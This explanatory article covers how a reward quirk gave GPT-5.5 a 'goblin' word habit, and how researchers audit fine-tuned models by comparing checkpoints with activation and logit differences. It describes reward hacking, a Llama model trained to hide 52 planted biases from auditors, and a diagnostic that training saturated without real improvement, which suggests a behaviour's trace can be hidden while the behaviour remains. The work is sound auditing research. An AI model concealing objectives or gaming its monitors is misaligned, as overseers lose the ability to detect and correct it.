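OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but a rough check can use 21, the smallest number that yields 76.2% (16 of 21). If the datasets were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, the probability that 16 or more would favour the creature words is 1.3%. The result is therefore unlikely to be chance, although the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests because OpenAI noticed this reward after looking at several.

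The 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how large the advantage was. Even a small advantage can make goblins much more common. Suppose that mentioning a goblin adds 0.1 to a reply's reward and that training includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. At the optimum, the odds of a mention grow by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05}=7.4$, so a word that appeared in 1% of replies ends up in about 7%. The mean reward rises by 0.006, which a developer would see as a slight improvement, if they noticed it at all.

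The audit also doesn't show which feature of the replies raised their reward scores. Replies with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured playfulness in general. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word in the same replies and scoring them again, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. If the reward does favour playfulness in general, it could promote another verbal tic even after the goblins are removed.

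### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it didn't directly explain goblins in other replies. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

We would expect equal proportions if training raised the word's logit by a similar amount everywhere. For a rare word, adding $\Delta$ to the logit multiplies its probability by about $e^{\Delta}$, whatever the starting point. If $\Delta=1.6$, a rate of 1% with the prompt becomes about 5%, and a rate of 0.01% without it becomes about 0.05%. The first change is four percentage points and the second is 0.04, so the second would look like a flat line near zero if both were charted on the same scale. Only the ratios show that the model hadn't learned to limit the habit to Nerdy conversations.

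OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other conversations. That is plausible, but the two curves alone don't prove it, because anything else in the same run that favoured goblins in all conversations would also have raised both. Retraining the model without the Nerdy reward, with everything else unchanged, would distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

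### From rewards to training data and back

A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward favours playful replies, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often during reinforcement learning. Developers reuse some of its replies as supervised examples, and the next model learns the habit from them before its own reinforcement learning begins.

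An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can grow. Human-written data contain 1 goblin per 10,000 replies, supervised training reproduces the rate in its data, and reinforcement learning multiplies the model's rate by five. For each new model, 30% of the supervised data are its predecessor's replies.

| Goblins per 10,000 replies | In the supervised data | After reinforcement learning |
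|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Second model | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Third model | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Fourth model, reward removed | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Fifth model, reward still absent | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The rate for the second model's data, for example, is $0.7\times1+0.3\times5=2.2$. Even after the developer removes the reward, the fourth model starts with more goblins in its data than any earlier model. If the developer also removed all reused replies that contain the word, the rate in the data would immediately fall to about 0.7. This is a reason to do both, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. However, doing both makes it harder to learn how much each contributed.

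The search counts how often particular tokens appear in the training data, which was useful here because the behaviour is the use of a word. But OpenAI doesn't say what share of the data mentioned goblins, how many of those examples came from earlier models, or how many goblins a model would produce if trained without those examples. The loop is therefore a reasonable explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published measurements of its last steps.

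Outsiders could study the supervised step separately. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) builds a dataset for this by giving Qwen3-4B a shortened Nerdy prompt with an added instruction to always include a goblin. The researchers generated replies to 10,000 ordinary requests, kept only those that mentioned a goblin, and set aside 1,000 prompts for testing. A model trained on this dataset would therefore see goblins much more often than one trained on many ordinary examples with a few goblins among them.

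### A search that began with a name

GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed them immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had posted on GitHub, and that it also banned mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes a user whose assistant kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

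These reports independently confirm that GPT-5.5 had the habit, but not where it came from, because only OpenAI has the reward scores, training data and logs. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only with the instruction in place could wrongly conclude that training had removed the habit. Similarly, testing GPT-4o after the Sunday change to its system prompt would have understated its sycophancy.

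Every step of the investigation depended on knowing which words to look for. OpenAI included "goblin" in its count after GPT-5.1 because one researcher had happened to notice it, and the later comparisons of personalities, rewards and training examples all relied on searching for creature words. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit only afterwards, and someone still had to check the context because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Users had originally complained that the model was too familiar, which has no fixed vocabulary to count. If the researcher had not noticed the first few uses of "goblin", OpenAI would have needed a method that lists words whose use has changed without being told which ones to check.

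## Comparing a model before and after training when the change is unknown

Several methods now compare two checkpoints and list words or topics that training has affected, without needing a description of the change in advance. Researchers test them by planting a change in a model and checking whether the method, or an AI agent that uses it, can identify the change. The results are good when the fine-tuning data cover a single subject, but less certain for ordinary training, which mixes many subjects.

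### Distance and direction

The simplest comparison of two checkpoints is their total divergence, but one number can't identify the behaviour that changed. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, describe fine-tuning in geometric terms that help explain why. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the reference model's weights. If the change is small, the average KL divergence between the two models is about

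$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each combination of weight changes. The square root of $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$ acts as a distance from the reference model. An update also has a direction, which determines the outputs that change.

If $\phi$ measures a behaviour, as in the first section, $\phi$ changes by about $\nabla\phi\cdot\Delta\theta$. Replacing $\Delta\theta$ with $-\Delta\theta$ leaves $D$ the same but reverses the change in behaviour. For example, suppose an assistant calls a tool in 10% of its replies. Raising the logit of a call by 0.2 increases the rate to 11.9%, and lowering it by 0.2 reduces the rate to 8.3%. These changes give divergences of 0.0019 and 0.0017 nats, so the divergence barely distinguishes an assistant that calls tools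 more often from one that calls them less.

Yuan and colleagues found similar contrasts in real training runs. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on translations in more than 100 languages and varied the weights that training could update. The table gives the change in the score for translating out of four languages, and in an average score for mathematics, coding and reasoning:

| What training updated | KL divergence | Translation | General ability |
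|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA matrices | 0.11 | −6.3 | −7.7 |
| Bottom 16 layers | 0.10 | −10.0 | −3.1 |
| Bottom 4 layers, then top 8 | 0.12 | +3.3 | +0.1 |
| All weights | 0.32 | −5.0 | −37.8 |

The first three models are about equally far from the original, but only one translates better. Distance still matters, despite the paper's subtitle, "Only Direction Matters in Fine-Tuning Instruct Models". Updating all the weights produced the largest divergence and by far the largest loss of general ability. In other runs, a stronger KL penalty reduced that loss. The paper is about better fine-tuning and doesn't test ways to detect a change.

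Finding the direction is easier for someone who already suspects a particular change. Li and colleagues, for instance, measured movement towards unsafe behaviour by comparing their model with a copy they had deliberately made unsafe. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular change has no such copy, and needs a way to describe in words how the two models differ.

### Activation differences on the first tokens

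Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for those words in the models' activations. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), works as follows:

1. Both models read the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts.
2. At each of the five positions, the researchers subtract the original model's activations in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, then average the result over all the texts.
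3. They convert each average difference into words. One technique, Logit Lens, applies the model's own output layer to it. Another, Patchscope, inserts it into a short prompt and records the words that the model predicts next.
4. They also add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates what it has learned.

With $h_{i,j}$ as the activations at position $j$ of text $i$, the average difference is

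$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h^{\text{new}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{i,j}\bigr)$$

Averaging helps here because differences specific to one text tend to cancel, while a shift common to all of them remains. It would work less well for a behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

In a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and exaggerated the difference training had made, it produced text about coffee for cat lovers.

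The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the ADL results and tried to work out what each model had trained on. Some agents could also send prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A grader that knew the answer scored each attempt from 1 to 5:

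| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

The abstract's claim that ADL makes an agent over 30 times better at finding specific details depends on the 1% in the last row. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% is presumably a share of individual attempts, and the ratio is imprecise.

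A grade of 2 is also a low standard. For the false-fact models, it required only identifying the topic, such as cake baking. For the bad-advice models, it required either identifying the topic or recognising that the advice was bad. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on financial questions learns little from an audit that identifies only finance as the topic, and would benefit more from learning that the advice had become reckless. Without sending prompts, the ADL agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models.

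#### Why the trace exists

Minder and colleagues argue that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes at every position, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the same part of the original model's:

$$\tilde h=P\,h^{\text{old}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{new}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

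This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so part of the improvement in training loss came from the same constant shift that ADL detects. The same intervention lowered the loss on ordinary web text in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the trace had made them worse at predicting unrelated text. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing other directions also disturbed that model.

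#### Ordinary text removes most of the signal

If the trace comes from uniform data, varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text. Even the smallest addition reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

The false facts did not disappear at the same rate as the trace. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest addition reduced the trace to the baseline, and the model also learned the facts less well. In the Qwen and Gemma models, learning declined much less. An ADL result with no clear topic therefore doesn't prove that a model is unchanged.

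Planted models may also be much easier to audit than real ones. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, so the 91% success rate is a poor guide to how ADL would perform on an ordinary post-training run. The agent did still identify a narrow fine-tune when they compared a model from before chat training with a version that had received both chat training and the fine-tune. Chat models that pick up one odd habit among many intended changes, as ChatGPT did with goblins, would be a harder test.

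### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead of their activations. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on ADL. The basic version of the new method has four steps:

1. Choose about 1,000 web texts unrelated to any suspected change.
2. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of each text. At every position, subtract the original model's logit for each vocabulary token from the fine-tuned model's.
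3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at that position.
4. Count how often each token appears in these sets of 100, and list the most frequent ones.

With $z^v(x)$ as the logit of token $v$ after text $x$, the quantity in the second step is

$$\Delta^v(x)=z^v_{\text{new}}(x)-z^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

If fine-tuning shifts every logit by the same amount, the probabilities and this ranking stay the same.

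Diff Mining can find changes in words so improbable that the model hardly ever writes them. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" after an unrelated sentence from 0.001% to 0.0074%, and the probability of "the" from 20% to 25%. Relative to the other words, the logit of "cake" has risen by 2 and that of "the" by about 0.3, but "the" contributes about 90 times as much to the KL divergence. The divergence at this position would therefore mostly reflect the small change in "the", while Diff Mining ranks "cake" first.

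In the model trained on false baking facts, the top 20 tokens include "Technique", "Frozen" and "Professional". (One of the false facts was that bakers should use frozen butter.) In the cat model, they include "cats", "kitten" and "furry". Finding divergence tokens required comparing the teacher with one that had a different preference, whereas Diff Mining needs only the model from before training as a comparison.

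The list can point to a secret word without containing it. For a guessing-game model whose secret word was "smile", the list included "selfies" and "photographers". Most of the other top entries combined a dash with a common word, which reflects a punctuation habit unrelated to the secret word.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and had no deliberately planted behaviour. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This is some evidence that the method can describe a broader change in style, although reasoning text has an unusually distinctive vocabulary.

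#### Comparison with earlier methods

Diff Mining did better than ADL when the fine-tuning data included ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-1.7B models trained on the baking facts, with up to twice as much web text as baking documents. At every ratio, a larger share of Diff Mining's tokens than of ADL's were relevant, and a GPT-5 agent made better guesses with them.

That comparison covers one planted subject in one small model. It also uses the Logit Lens version of ADL, although Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gave better results. It therefore doesn't show how much better Diff Mining is than the full method. Even in the most diluted mixture, baking documents made up a third of the examples, which is probably a far larger share than any single unwanted habit would have in a commercial model's training data.

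An earlier method, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the difference between two models' logits while the fine-tuned model generates text, so that rare behaviours appear more often. An auditor can then see the behaviour itself rather than a list of words. But Kocher and colleagues point out that a word far down the ranking may need so much amplification to appear that the text becomes incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't require either model to generate text.

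#### Separating several changes

A single list can mix words from several unrelated changes. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the logit increases in a matrix $M$, with one row for each position in the texts and one column for each token. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate it as

$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each group at each position. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, one of five groups contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. An auditor who didn't know the training data would have to work out that this group reflected the documents' format.

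Dilution with web text can also produce misleading results. It often made pornographic and vulgar words more prominent, which an auditor could mistake for a sign of a hidden purpose. The added text may have contained these words, or the dilution may have partly undone earlier training that suppressed them.

### A model with 52 hidden biases

The most demanding test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B whose trainers had taught it 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer and trained it to hide these biases. In an earlier auditing game with a model of this kind, some human teams failed to find the hidden objective after tens of hours of work.

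Kocher and colleagues report that Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the biases in a single pass over web text. The most frequent token was "AI", which was in the top 100 at 60.6% of positions and matches the theme common to all the biases. Some of the other tokens were:

| Token | Share of positions in the top 100 | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in code written in Kotlin |
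| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic | 11.5% | They prefer chemical elements with the atomic number in brackets |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| math | 8.9% | They prefer replies that reassure users that mathematics can be hard |

These frequencies are far above chance. If the 100 tokens at each position were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, any given token would appear at 0.1% of positions. But some tokens on the list seem unrelated to any bias. "For", "in" and "to" each appeared at more than 7% of positions.

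The tokens also give much less information than a description of the biases would. "Chocolate" is a good clue because asking for a few recipes would soon reveal the habit. "Math" could mean that the model has become better or worse at calculation, or that it uses more equations, but nobody would infer from it that the model reassures its users. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had, so their figure of one third is the share of biases for which the method produced a clue. They don't report how many biases an auditor without that list would have confirmed.

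The choice of text also matters. One of the planted beliefs was that reward models prefer Spanish replies containing a colour word. On English web text, no colour word ranked in the top 52 tokens, but on multilingual text "color" ranked first. Similarly, on arithmetic problems, "odds" appeared among the top tokens, which corresponds to a belief about how to write probabilities. The English result is expected, because the 52nd token appeared at 7.0% of positions. A word whose logit rises only in contexts that make up less than 7% of the text can't reach that frequency, however strong the effect is there, so counting over positions hides rare conditions much as a mean does.

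It is unclear whether Diff Mining would have found the goblins early. A 175% rise in a rare word's frequency corresponds to an increase of about 1.0 in its logit if the effect is even across contexts. Diff Mining would detect this only if few other tokens' logits rose by more, which depends on what else changed between the two models. An audit using only ordinary web text could also miss a habit confined to one personality, so it would make sense to repeat the audit with each system prompt users can choose.

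Diff Mining requires all the logits from two models with the same tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. A developer who has both checkpoints needs few resources to run it, but an outside user who receives only text can't use it. A list of words is best used to decide which prompts to try next. Both models' replies to those prompts then show how often the behaviour occurs.

### From a known shift to training examples

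Once a test has confirmed a shift, the next step is to find its source. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate several ways to do this in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, using a model trained on harmful medical advice. They chose in advance to study how often the model recommends urgent care when a user describes an emergency, so their case was not a blind audit.

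They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small chat model, and searched its replies to 93 urgent prompts for phrases that recommend immediate help. They also trained a control model on correct medical advice with the same settings:

| Model | Replies that recommend urgent care |
|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% |
| Trained on harmful advice | 10.8% |
| Trained on correct advice | 36.6% |

The control makes it unlikely that medical fine-tuning in general caused the fall. The original model's 29.0% is a weak starting point, but the larger Llama-3.1-8B dropped even more, from 46.2% to 2.2%.

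#### Layers

Ciaperoni and colleagues compared the two versions of the small model layer by layer to locate the change. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts with similar activations in one version also have similar activations in the other. The early layers matched closely, and the largest difference was in the third layer from the end.

They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer with the original model's at every generation step. This raised the fine-tuned model's urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. The reverse replacement reduced the original model's rate from 29.0% to 10.8%. Replacing activations at the third layer instead did not significantly restore the fine-tuned model's rate.

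This is less specific than it sounds, because only two of the model's 24 layers come after the replacement, so the original model has already done most of the computation by then. The researchers point out that replacing the final layer's activations would trivially reproduce the original output. Their result for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because they replaced the activations at layer 13 of 32. The replies again became more like the original model's, and a judge model rated them nearly as safe as the original's.

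#### Words in the prompt

The researchers next used Integrated Gradients to find which words in a user's message had gained influence. This method estimates each word's contribution to a reply by adding up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real prompt. TAME, described in an earlier section, scored words in the training data instead.

In one example prompt, the word "headache" had the most influence on the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the original model's influence scores showed that "mild" had gained the most influence, and it did so again when the fine-tuning was repeated with other random seeds. This is consistent with the model having learned to play down symptoms, but one prompt is weak evidence of a general pattern.

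A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B shows how such a comparison can mislead. When the researchers added "but it's probably something serious" to the urgent prompts, the original model recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the model trained on harmful medical data hardly changed. A control model trained on creative writing didn't respond significantly either, so the weaker response may not have been specific to the harmful data, and it doesn't establish that this data made the model ignore signs of danger. The low overall rate of urgent-care recommendations was specific to the harmful data, since the control model's rate was 48.4%.

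#### Training examples

Finally, they took one reply in which the small model told a user to relax and wait, and searched for training examples that could have taught it this response. For each training example $z$, they computed

$$s(z)=\cos\bigl(\nabla\ell(z),\ \nabla\ell(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's reply and $\ell$ is the loss on the reply tokens. A high score means that training on $z$ pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the reply itself would.

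The highest-scoring example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort, possible signs of a heart attack. Its answer attributed the symptoms to anxiety or muscle strain and recommended relaxing, and getting medical care only if they persisted or got worse. Most of the other top ten examples also had answers that would delay care in an emergency.

This is a plausible source, but gradients may not have been necessary to find it. A simple search for similar text also found an answer advising someone with chest pressure to relax and wait. The whole dataset consists of harmful medical advice, so many of its answers probably advise delaying care. The researchers did not compare the highest-scoring examples with ten random ones, which would have shown how much the gradient score adds. They also did not retrain the model without the highest-scoring examples, which would have tested whether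 those examples caused the change.

### When a diagnostic becomes a training target

*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (He and Hu, 2026) shows how adding a useful diagnostic to the training objective can go wrong. A developer might do this to keep the model from drifting unnoticed. The paper studies in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

The diagnostic uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The model reads two prompts, one with correctly labelled examples and one with the labels shuffled. Let $p$ and $q$ be the attention weights at the last token of each prompt. The diagnostic is the average of $\|p-q\|$ over several layers. A large value means that attention changes when the labels do, which in-context learning seems to require.

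Since $p$ and $q$ each consist of non-negative numbers that sum to one,

$$\|p-q\|^2=\|p\|^2+\|q\|^2-2\,p\cdot q\le 2$$

so the diagnostic can't exceed $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. It reaches that ceiling only if attention falls entirely on one token in each prompt, and on a different one each time. Nothing in the formula requires either token to be useful.

He and Hu fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 5,000 steps with a term in the objective that rewarded a higher value. They also measured accuracy on 240 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 0.25:

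| | Start | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention diagnostic | 0.516 | 1.413 |
| Share of cases where attention peaks on an example's label | 58% | 26% |
| Accuracy gain from correct rather than shuffled labels | −0.020 | −0.010 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.371 | 0.279 |

(The starting values for the last two rows come from step 100.) The diagnostic nearly reached its ceiling, but the model did not learn to use the correct labels on these questions. Its attention had moved from the labels to formatting and other parts of the examples. In a run without the extra term, MMLU accuracy ended at 0.375.

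The fall in MMLU accuracy amounts to about 22 questions, and the main runs used a single random seed, so its exact size is uncertain. On the harder test of in-context learning, the gain from correct labels was close to zero in the other fine-tuned models too. On a simpler test with arbitrary labels, the model with the saturated diagnostic gained 0.352 from correct labels, more than any of the others. The experiment shows that the diagnostic could nearly triple while general knowledge declined and the harder test showed no improvement, but it doesn't show that maximising the diagnostic destroyed in-context learning.

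Objectives that kept the model close to the original instead of maximising the diagnostic preserved its MMLU accuracy. He and Hu still consider attention measures useful for models that haven't been trained against them, and the same condition applies to the other diagnostics here. If a developer penalised the activation differences that ADL uses, training might remove the behaviour's trace from them but leave the behaviour itself. The model with 52 biases tests this only partly, because its trainers taught it to hide the biases in conversation but didn't train it against Diff Mining. Keeping at least one behavioural test out of training provides a check on the other diagnostics.

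Tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs also can't certify, even in principle, how the model will behave after further training, because two models with identical outputs can have different weights and respond differently to the same update. A developer who fine-tunes a model that has passed an audit therefore has to test the new checkpoint too.
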